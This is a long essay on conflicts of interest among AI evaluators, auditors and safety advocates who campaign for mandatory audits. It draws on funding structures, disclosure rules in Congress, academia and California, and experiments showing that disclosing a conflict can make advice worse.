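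Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. This is a fair criticism of voluntary access, and it also supports a legal mandate. A developer legally required to admit auditors could replace one it disliked but could not refuse them all.

Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its shared research center also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with somebody they were auditing would generally count as conflicted. Staff with such ties can stay out of particular evaluations, and METR says it discloses any conflicts it can't mitigate. But excluding people leaves a small organization with fewer experts to do the work.

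### Zico Kolter's two roles

Zico Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and sits on the board of OpenAI, a Gray Swan customer, so he has duties to both companies. In September 2024, OpenAI made him chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model.

If Kolter still owns shares in Gray Swan, as founders usually do, he has an actual conflict of interest whenever OpenAI considers hiring the company. As a director, he should want the best tests at a reasonable price, but as a shareholder he gains if Gray Swan gets the contract. He also has a conflict if the committee must decide whether Gray Swan's tests are thorough enough to support a release. None of this shows that he has favored either company.

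Recusal would easily resolve the conflict over contracts, because other people at OpenAI can choose a supplier. It would be harder to use for release decisions, because if Gray Swan tested most of OpenAI's important models, a chair who recused himself each time would miss much of the committee's main work. OpenAI's announcement of his appointment mentioned his position at Gray Swan but set out no recusal terms, so outsiders can't tell which decisions he stays out of, if any.

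Kolter has competing interests in regulation. A testing mandate could help Gray Swan, but it would impose duties on OpenAI, which gives him a reason to hesitate that an advocate who owned only a testing company would not have.

### Vendors who endorse bills

Some companies support bills under their own names. For example, the chief executive of Scorecard, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, endorsed SB 53. A legislator who knows what the company sells can give its endorsement less weight. Scorecard also had little to gain directly, because SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside evaluators.

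An organization's name does not always reveal its commercial interests. The September letter listed FAR.AI alongside consumer groups and civil liberties campaigners, with no indication that it does paid work for AI developers. Daniel Kokotajlo signed as a member of the AI Futures Project, though he also sits on the board of Apollo, a company that could sell the audits the signatories demanded. The letter listed only one affiliation for each individual, which may explain the omission. A brief disclosure would have let senators identify the signatories with a possible commercial connection.

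The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which Hendrycks' charity set up, also signed the letter. The Fund therefore still supported mandatory audits more than two years after he announced his divestment from Gray Swan.

### What the auditing paper recommends

The most detailed proposal for avoiding these conflicts is Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI released at its launch. It calls for outsiders to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. The paper's recommendations on conflicts of interest cover the following points:

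- **Equity.** The lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company. Anyone else on the team should disclose any shares they hold. The authors rejected a complete ban because many experts own shares in frontier developers, and former employees of private companies often can't sell quickly.
- **Dependence on clients.** An auditing firm should not rely on one client for a material part of its revenue. Other industries often draw the line at 10 or 15 percent, but the authors did not choose a figure.
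- **Cooling-off periods.** People should have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or the other way. The authors gave no length. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor.
- **Disclosure.** Auditors should reveal financial and advisory ties, preferably in a public register.

A limit on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one client would be hard to meet in such a small market. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each one below 15 percent, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10 percent. It would probably need other customers, but consulting for the same developers would create a new conflict. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditing and consulting to be strictly separated.

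Five of the paper's 48 authors worked for companies with a commercial interest in audits: two at Apollo, two at AIUC and one at UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. Others worked at nonprofits that evaluate models, including METR and Transluce. The title page lists these affiliations, but neither it nor the acknowledgments contains a declaration of interests. Readers would have to look elsewhere, such as in Brundage's launch announcement, to learn that AIUC and Fathom had donated to the lead author's organization. The omission is surprising because the paper recommends public registers of auditors' financial stakes.

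Some of the paper's recommendations could help the authors' employers. It urges governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses and to demand that frontier developers have explicit insurance for AI risks. Its appendix describes insurers as "natural principals" for auditing services, meaning they are well placed to hire auditors. AIUC could profit from all of this.

Other passages in the paper go against the same companies' interests. The paper warns that giving developers broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off, even though this would make audit certificates very valuable. It calls for an oversight body that can take away an auditor's accreditation. It also argues for moving away from direct payment by developers, the arrangement Apollo prefers, and says insurance is better suited to the risks of using AI than to those of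 developing frontier models. A paper written mainly to create business for auditors would probably have left these points out. Still, Brundage's co-authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, so the paper can't show what any one company wanted.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that evaluation organizations founded in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and includes a rule that payment should not depend on results. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, applies it by refusing to let developers control its research or finances.

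The organizations that must follow AEF-1 also wrote it, so they had a reason to avoid rules that would disqualify them. Some AVERI staff worked on the text, but AVERI doesn't consider it sufficient. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" to come later.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) is much harsher in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He says the standard requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor of the audited company owns part of them, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them. He also criticizes how it treats family and friends, and says it fails to address evaluators' fear of losing future access.

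Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with a hypothetical man who starts an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to found an evaluation organization. Their father, who has been asked to invest in the company, funds the evaluator through his charity. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job with new equity. He is clearly not independent, even though he owns no shares at the time.

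Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, which now has a team evaluating Anthropic. A rule that covers only current employment would allow that person to join the team immediately, but a cooling-off period would keep them off it for a while. California's AB 1405 includes a limited cooling-off rule.

Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR can therefore truthfully say that it takes nothing from Anthropic while benefiting from donations by someone who has invested in the company. Tallinn has long donated to work on AI risk, and there is no evidence that he has tried to influence METR's findings. A rule requiring evaluators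 to publish major donors' holdings would let readers judge such links.

Rajiv Dattani has an even closer connection to the market. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that he sits on METR's board and co-founded AIUC. He could therefore profit from an audit mandate. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it also has an apparent conflict when it evaluates the company, because Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann has invested in AIUC. Keeping Dattani out of board decisions about Anthropic would largely resolve that conflict.

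Bak-Coleman concludes from links like these that the evaluators are not meaningfully independent of the industry. The links are good reasons for stricter rules, but they do not show that any particular evaluation was wrong. Another team with similar access would have to repeat the evaluation to show that.

### Why it matters who pays the auditor

Almost every arrangement described so far lets the developer choose its evaluator. The best evidence of how much harm this can do comes from an experiment on factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required many heavily polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

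The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements to catch false reports. In the second year, auditors could earn more by reporting accurately.

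Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), but the researchers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors had often reported figures just under the limit. Under the new system, they were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the problem wasn't limited to a few dishonest firms.

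Better audits also reduced pollution. Plants in the new system cut theirs by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the normal variation between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, apparently because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report of a serious violation.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeated measurements or bonuses. A payment pool without repeated measurements might achieve much less. Rules such as Apollo's and SecureBio's, which forbid payment that depends on the result, would probably not have solved Gujarat's problem, because an auditor whose fee is fixed can still lose next year's contract.

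The same reform would be harder to apply to AI audits than to pollution audits. A second engineer can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are good enough. Repeating an AI evaluation also requires access to the same version of the model. And with perhaps ten frontier developers and only a few qualified auditors, even random assignment would repeatedly pair the same developers and auditors. But AI evaluators depend heavily on their public reputation, so they have more to lose than a little-known factory auditor if a false report is exposed.

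### Proposals for pooled and assigned payment

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a system that resembles part of the Gujarat reform. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, so even the smallest contribution would exceed everything AVERI had raised by its launch.

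An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. This arrangement would remove the incentive to please one client to keep its business. Rotation would help with the friendships that develop during long assignments, but a new team would have to learn a complicated company from the beginning.

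The plan's main weakness is that the industry could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, should convene the first members and provide the initial money. No single company could then dismiss an assessor, but the companies together could threaten the fund by withholding money if they disliked its choices. Evaluators with strict rules might also hesitate to take the fund's money. FAR.AI's 10 percent cap, for instance, also applies to money from charities acting on behalf of developers, and might therefore apply to money from this fund.

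Brundage and colleagues listed several others who could pay for audits, including regulators, insurers, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and the whole industry through a compulsory levy. They did not recommend one, because there was little evidence on how well the alternatives worked, but they called for progress by the end of 2026. The laws that followed made little progress, since Illinois and California both let the assessed company hire and pay its own auditor.

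An insurer that pays for audits should want accurate ones, because if it relies on a falsely favorable audit, it may have to pay for the resulting accident. This incentive is strongest for frequent, moderate losses, such as an AI agent leaking customers' data. It is weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than the insurer owns, because the insurer would go bankrupt and other people would bear the rest of the loss. A company that sells both audits and insurance, as AIUC does, may also be tempted to approve a doubtful customer and hope that no claim follows.

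If a regulator ran a levy, developers could not choose their auditors or stop paying. But the regulator would have to decide which auditors qualify, and those already approved would have an interest in keeping competitors out. A levy would also guarantee the profession an income, so a founder hoping to be approved would have as much reason to disclose a financial interest when campaigning for a levy as when campaigning for mandatory audits.

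## Disclosure, recusal and divestment

In most settings, a founder who owns part of an auditing company can campaign for mandatory audits without having to disclose the stake. American law requires lobbyists to disclose who pays them and many officials to disclose their assets, but it seldom requires advocates to disclose theirs.

### What witnesses, lobbyists and authors must reveal

The US House of Representatives comes closest, with its "Truth in Testimony" rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), witnesses from outside government must list any federal grants and contracts, and any money from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing. The list covers the past 36 months and includes money paid to the organization the witness represents. Witnesses must also disclose whether they are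 a fiduciary of any organization with an interest in the subject. A fiduciary normally has a legal duty to put another party's interests first, but here the term includes directors, officers and advisers.

A founder in Hendrycks' position would therefore have had to name Gray Swan at a House hearing on AI testing, because he advised it, but could have left out his shares. He would still have had to name the company after divesting, because he stayed on as an adviser. An investor who owned a tenth of the company but had no role in it would not have had to mention it.

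Witnesses have to give amounts only for government money. If a Gray Swan executive had testified for the company, the House would have learned the size of the company's contract with the British government but not of the executive's own stake. The rule doesn't require the second figure because it was aimed at recipients of government money rather than at people who would profit from a new law. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Truth in Testimony* presents the original version as part of a campaign to limit lobbying by groups that receive taxpayers' money. The House added foreign money after investigations found that foreign governments had given think tanks millions of dollars, as POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* recounts. The question about fiduciaries comes closest to covering people who would profit from a new law, and Legilist (2021) records a resolution, never adopted by the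 House, that would have replaced it with a narrower question about foreign payments.

The House's disclosure rule has two other gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* requires witnesses to state whether they represent themselves or an organization. A founder who also runs a charity can name only the charity, which keeps the company's government contracts out of the record. The House is also supposed to publish the answers a day before the hearing, but if that isn't practicable, it can wait until the day after, when legislators have heard the testimony.

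House committees can add their own disclosure requirements. The Foreign Affairs Committee, for example, makes witnesses disclose foreign government payments they are still negotiating. Another committee could require witnesses to list shares they own or have been promised, without waiting for the House to change its rule.

The Senate has no equivalent rule for all its committees, so each committee decides what to ask witnesses to disclose. Daniel Kokotajlo would have had to list his seat on Apollo's board if he had testified at a House hearing on AI agents, but at the Senate hearing in September 2026 he had to list it only if the committee asked.

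The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers paid lobbying of Congress and the executive branch. Lobbying firms, and organizations with their own lobbyists, file quarterly reports on the issues they worked on and the money involved. Testimony at a hearing does not count as lobbying under the act, and employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for their employer do not have to register. Even registered lobbyists do not have to list their own investments. The act does not apply to state legislatures, so it did not cover lobbying on California's SB 1047.

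California's Political Reform Act did apply to lobbying on SB 1047. It requires organizations that employ or hire lobbyists to report every quarter what they spent and which bills they tried to influence. These reports can show that a charity lobbied for the bill, but not what its director owned. The act also requires state legislators to disclose their investments, so a voter could find out whether a member of the committee that heard Hendrycks had shares in an AI company. It did not require Hendrycks to disclose his own.

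Academic publishing has stricter disclosure rules, so an AI researcher can have a stronger duty to disclose when publishing a test than when asking a legislature to require one. The standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers advisory roles, patents, stock and stock options. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells authors to declare both the funding for a paper and related financial activities outside it, which should include shares in a company that sells the kind of test the paper is about.

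Economists have tried to extend the academic standard to politics. The American Economic Association (AEA)'s *Disclosure Policy* urges economists to follow its principles in newspaper articles, broadcasts and testimony to federal and state legislative committees. Authors must also disclose the interests of close relatives and partners. The Western Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* takes the same approach and sets a threshold of $10,000 in financial support from an interested party over three years. A founder's unsold shares might escape that threshold, because the company may not have paid the founder anything yet. But the AEA's *Disclosure Examples* would cover them, because its test for doubtful cases is whether a reasonable person would be embarrassed if a journalist later discovered the relationship. Outside their journals, the associations urge disclosure but do not require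 it. Conlow (2024) argues that economics has failed to adopt ethical standards like those of other professions that influence policy.

The table shows how these rules apply to a founder who, like Hendrycks in early July 2024, directs a charity campaigning for a bill, advises a testing company and owns shares in it.

| Rule | Where it applies | Would the founder have to name the company? | Would the founder have to reveal the shares? |
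|---|---|---|---|
| House "Truth in Testimony" | House hearings | Yes, as an adviser | No |
| Senate practice | Senate hearings | Only if the committee asks | Only if the committee asks |
| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Paid federal lobbying | Only if the company takes part in the lobbying | No |
| California Political Reform Act | Paid state lobbying | Only if the company takes part in the lobbying | No |
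| Medical journals' standard form | Research articles | Yes | Yes |
| NeurIPS | Research papers | Yes, if related to the paper | Yes, if related to the paper |
| American Economic Association | Its journals, and testimony as a recommendation | Probably | Probably |

This comparison mostly supports the suspicion that rules cover an auditor's stake in the company it audits more often than an advocate's stake in the market for audits. The AI audit laws and the evaluators' AEF-1 standard focus on ties between an auditor and a developer, and lobbying law does not cover advocates' shares. However, the House rule applies to some advocates because of their roles, and the academic rules can cover advocates' shares as well.

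An auditor's conflict is easier to regulate than an advocate's because it involves a particular client. A rule for advocates has to define how closely a company must be connected to a bill. The House's rule already refers to any organization with "an interest in the subject matter", so extending it to shares in such organizations would not require a new legal concept.

The gap extends beyond the United States. Giorgio Monti, a law professor who helped write a disclosure policy for competition scholars, told ProMarket that very few of the jurisdictions his group surveyed had disclosure rules. The group's guidelines cover interviews and social media, and they encourage members to ask for a round of disclosures before conference talks begin. A legislative committee could easily ask its witnesses for disclosures before they testify.

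### An experiment in which disclosure made things worse

More disclosure is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make decisions worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes their experiment in full.

The 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, acted as advisers or estimators in valuing six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down a guess. They earned more for guessing accurately. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers were told of the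 conflict in a note in large, bold type directly under the advice.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
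| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When the conflict was disclosed, the advice rose by $4.00, but estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. These estimators earned less than those who did not know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate because the listener has been warned (moral licensing), or they may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it (strategic exaggeration). A founder at a hearing who felt licensed in this way might think, "They know I own a testing company, so I can make the best case for testing and leave the doubts to them."

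People tended to undervalue the jars even when advisers had no conflict of interest, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimates closer to the true value. Estimators who received a disclosure were almost exactly right on average ($18.14 against $18.16), but they did badly because their individual guesses were far off in both directions.

A second experiment in Cain's dissertation avoided this problem by using houses in Pittsburgh, which the 261 participants could value more accurately. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand about $255,000. Advisers exaggerated even though each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, which gave the advisers a reputation to protect.

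Sunita Sah, who has run many of the later experiments, repeated the main house-price study from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict of interest. The effects on listeners were weak or absent in the new study, but when she combined the results of both studies, disclosure left listeners financially worse off. The finding about advisers is therefore better supported than the finding about listeners.

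### Why listeners don't discount enough

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students also learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions still strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A senator who hears that an audit would prevent half of all AI accidents may start from "half" and adjust too little, even after learning that the witness sells audits.

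Disclosure can also put social pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh for an experiment with two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. Advisers with a conflict of interest could win a prize only if their partner picked the worse lottery. When advisers didn't disclose the conflict, 42 percent of partners picked the worse lottery. When they did, 76 percent picked it, even though they trusted the advice less. Partners felt that refusing would deprive the adviser of a prize. The pressure weakened if partners could choose in private or change their minds later, or if someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict.

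In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) identified a related worry among people receiving advice, that rejecting it will look like an accusation of bias. This worry also diminished when an outside source disclosed the adviser's conflict of interest. A committee could easily apply both findings by printing witnesses' interests on the agenda.

Readers seem to discount research when they learn of a conflict of interest. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people value an economics paper with a conflict at 61 percent of one without. But the discount depends little on the amount of money involved. Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports that a $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37 percent and a $1 million fee by 44 percent. If legislators react the same way, an adviser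 with a few thousand dollars in shares will lose almost as much credibility as a founder with millions.

Evidence on how working scientists respond to disclosures is mixed. *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*, an article in Lab Manager, describes a study in which disclosures did not affect how reviewers judged submitted papers. But *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that when medical journals' policy changes led authors to disclose conflicts, other researchers cited those authors' earlier articles less.

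Listeners can also discount conflicted advice too heavily. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) studied advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict. The paper describes a "disclosure penalty", meaning damage to the relationship between adviser and listener that the quality of the advice did not justify. A founder who is right about testing may face the same penalty, and the public may be harmed if legislators reject a good rule because of it.

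### When disclosure helps

The advisers in the coin and house experiments could not get rid of their conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have one. Each adviser told a partner how many dots in a large grid were filled, and chose to earn either $5 if the partner guessed accurately or $10 if the partner guessed at least 100 dots too high. When the partner would not learn of the choice, 63 percent of advisers took the conflicted option, compared with 33 percent when the partner would learn of it.

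As a result, the average advice was 8 dots too high with disclosure and 62 dots too high without it. Of the partners who received a disclosure, 35 percent guessed correctly, compared with 14 percent of those who did not. In another experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, mandatory disclosure cut the share who accepted the conflict from 39 percent to 16 percent. Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well, probably because partners were told when an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

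These results suggest that the timing of a disclosure rule matters a lot. Someone who runs a campaigning charity has a reason to turn down shares in a testing company if they know that every future hearing will begin with a list of their shares. A founder who first hears of the rule on the day of the hearing already has the shares and is in much the same position as the advisers with the coin jars. The experiment also involved very little money, and many people who would give up a chance at $10 to look honest might not give up a stake worth millions.

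Professional standards may also help. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, who are taught to put clients first. Among people without such training, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. AI safety advocates have no shared code of conduct covering what they owe legislators, so it's hard to predict which group they would resemble.

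Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the studies favorable to disclosure prove less than they seem to. In several of them, listeners could tell that a biased adviser was lying because the advice fell outside the range of possible answers. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure helped when listeners could punish bad advice, but punishment in their experiment was always accurate. Real advisers with a conflict usually believe what they say, and nobody can prove otherwise. This criticism is convincing for studies of how disclosure changes advice, but it is less damaging to Sah and Loewenstein's finding that disclosure can lead advisers to refuse conflicts, because refusing a conflict removes unconscious bias as well as lies.

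### From the laboratory to the hearing room

None of these experiments involved legislators. A legislator hears from more than one witness, has staff who can check claims, and votes days or weeks after the founder testifies. The pressure to please the founder should therefore be much weaker than the pressure to please an adviser who is in the room.

Robertson found that disclosure helped laypeople when unbiased advisers were also available. Disclosure could help legislators in the same way, because a legislator who learns of a founder's shares can call an academic who has none. But the other witnesses at a hearing on AI may work for developers or their investors, and hearing from witnesses with opposing biases does not replace hearing from an unbiased expert. A committee that wants disclosure to work should therefore invite a witness without a stake.

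But advice about the coin jars was easier to check than advice about legislation, because the experimenter could count the coins and tell everyone the answer. A legislature may never find out whether requiring annual audits prevented a catastrophe, so poor advice may not hurt the founder's reputation. Bias is also harder to detect in technical subjects. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* quotes Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, as saying that only highly specialized experts can easily recognize a biased opinion. Most legislators could not tell from a founder's testimony whether a proposed test was needed or would just make the founder money.

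Moral licensing may also work differently on advocates. A student advising others on the value of a jar of coins presumably feels some duty to be neutral, which disclosure relaxes. A campaigner already feels entitled to argue for one side, so disclosure may remove less restraint. The danger that it will do so is greater in private meetings over a bill's wording, where a legislator's staff may treat the same campaigner as a technical adviser.

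The case for disclosing commercial interests to legislators is fairly strong, because disclosure can discourage advocates from acquiring a stake and lets legislators know when to look for a second opinion. These benefits don't depend on disclosure making witnesses more honest.

### What each remedy removes and costs

Graham and colleagues (2025), who study conflicts of interest in biomedical research, call for more evaluation of remedies other than disclosure. Until those evaluations are done, comparing remedies depends more on reasoning than on experiments. In the earlier invented example of a law for frontier developers, the founder's 10 percent stake would gain $2.4 million if an audit mandate passed. That founder is a useful test case for comparing the remedies.

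Disclosure ends the secrecy, and the founder loses little except some credibility. The whole $2.4 million remains, along with whatever influence it has on the founder's judgment.

Recusal means the founder stays out of the campaign. This removes the founder's direct influence but not the financial gain, since the shares still rise if colleagues get the law passed. Those colleagues may also know what their director owns and hope to please him or her. A large organization with an independent board can manage without the founder, but a small charity may lose the only expert whom legislators have heard of. A narrower recusal would let the founder argue publicly for the bill while a colleague without shares handled the sections on testing and audits. This could remove much of the temptation, since an advocate can have more money at stake in the details of a bill than in its passage.

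A blind trust hands the shares to an independent trustee, who can sell them and buy other investments without telling the owner. This suits a politician with a portfolio of listed shares. It does little for a founder whose only significant asset is a stake in one startup, because the founder knows what the trustee holds and that the trustee will struggle to sell it. US federal ethics rules account for this by treating the original assets in an official's blind trust as a possible conflict until the trustee has disposed of them.

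A company can promise not to sell the service that the law would require, as Gray Swan did with compliance audits. In the invented example, the entire gain comes from audits, so a binding promise would remove it. The promise is less effective if the company also sells tools that help developers pass an audit. It needs to bind any future owner too, or the founder could profit by selling the company to a buyer who will do the audits.

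Unlike the other remedies, a company's promise not to perform the audits its founder advocates takes business away from other shareholders and employees, who may have had nothing to do with the campaign. The public may also lose a good auditor. If every company whose founder supports audits makes this promise, the work will go to companies that cared less about the law.

A company that gives up its patents can no longer use them to block competitors or charge royalties, but it can still profit from its own sales. SawStop offered to give up one patent after a mandate. A better promise would cover every patent that competitors need and would apply whether or not the law passed. An AI testing company's advantage more likely comes from private test questions and records of successful attacks. Publishing those could ruin the tests, because developers could train their models to pass them. The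 company could instead promise to license the questions and records to other auditors at a fixed, published price.

Full divestment removes a founder's entire future financial gain, which disclosure and recusal cannot do. Friendships, loyalty and any wish for influence may still affect the founder's judgment. The founder also keeps any money already made because the bill was expected to pass, so a founder who wants to avoid profiting from the campaign would need to sell before it starts. Selling could cost anything from almost nothing to a fortune, depending on how well the startup does afterwards.

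### The trouble with private shares

A founder's shares in a startup are hard to sell. The company often has to approve the buyer, and it or its existing investors may have the right to match any offer. A buyer who knows that the founder has promised to sell can also offer less. The founder can't sell shares that they haven't yet earned through continued work, but they can give up the right to them.

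Tax can add to the cost of divesting. A founder who paid almost nothing for shares and sells them for $1 million generally owes tax on nearly the whole amount. Federal officials who must sell investments for ethical reasons can obtain a certificate that lets them postpone the tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds, but private advocates who sell for the same reason cannot.

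Founders who can't find a buyer can return their shares to the company, give them to a charity they don't run, or sign a binding agreement to give away any increase in value after a certain date. If a stake is worth $5 million on that date and $7.4 million after the law passes, the founder would eventually keep $5 million and give away $2.4 million.

That agreement has to start before investors expect the law. Otherwise the founder would still lose money if the bill failed, and so would have a financial reason to campaign. The agreement would also require the founder to give up growth unrelated to the law, because nobody could reliably separate it from growth the law caused.

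Whichever method a founder chooses, outsiders may have to trust that the founder has followed it, as they do with Hendrycks' divestment. A short letter from Gray Swan could have settled the matter without revealing the price, by giving the date of the transfer and the kind of recipient and confirming that he had no right to future shares.

### Would strict rules drive experts away?

A legislature that refused to hear from anyone with shares in an AI safety company would exclude many of the people who test frontier models for a living. Under such a rule, Marius Hobbhahn could not have told senators what Apollo had learned about deceptive models unless he first gave up his interest in the company, which he runs. Large developers would still have plenty of employees and lawyers to present their side, so the rule could leave legislators less informed and more dependent on those developers.

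Monti made a similar point about research in an interview with ProMarket, saying that it is "not smart" to reject work merely because somebody funded it, and that readers should judge its quality and know who paid. His co-author Magali Eben added that nobody has a reliable measure of how much to discount funded work.

The worry is much weaker for people who lead campaigns. A witness answers questions for an hour, and legislators can easily call another. The director of an organization that sponsors a bill may spend months influencing its wording, often in private, while owing the charity undivided judgment. Asking that person to choose between the shares and the campaign does not silence them, because they can keep the shares and testify openly as a company founder. A charity can adopt this rule in its own conflict policy without legislation.

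Such a rule would still deter some people. A talented researcher might start a company and never join a charity's campaign, or join the campaign and never start the company. Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that some would decline the shares, but nobody has tested this with sums as large as a founder's stake.

### A model disclosure statement

A disclosure is useful when the witness tells legislators what they own and how the bill could change its value. A witness who says only "I am a co-founder of an AI company" leaves legislators to work out the connection to the bill. The witness should disclose this before beginning the argument, and the committee should also print it so that disclosure doesn't depend on the witness alone.

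The witness should not add that the shares do not influence their views, because nobody can check this. If the law requires the disclosure, the witness should say so. Taha and Petrocelli found in *Disclosures About Disclosures* that people discounted conflicted advice more when they knew the adviser had to disclose the conflict, partly because a disclosure that seems voluntary makes the adviser look trustworthy.

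Mentioning real limits on the conflict also helps. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust in a paper rose by 12 percent when readers learned that a company supplying the data had given up its right to review the results, according to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*. A witness who did not help draft the sections of a bill they could profit from should therefore say so.

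An invented founder, testifying where no law requires disclosure, might say:

> I direct the Ostrander Institute, which is sponsoring this bill. I also founded Larkfield, which sells safety tests to AI developers. I own 8 percent of it and advise it without pay. The bill would require those developers to test their models, so it could bring customers to Larkfield and raise the value of my shares. I have taken no part in drafting the testing sections. My colleague Ana Brandt, who owns no shares in Larkfield, can answer questions about them.
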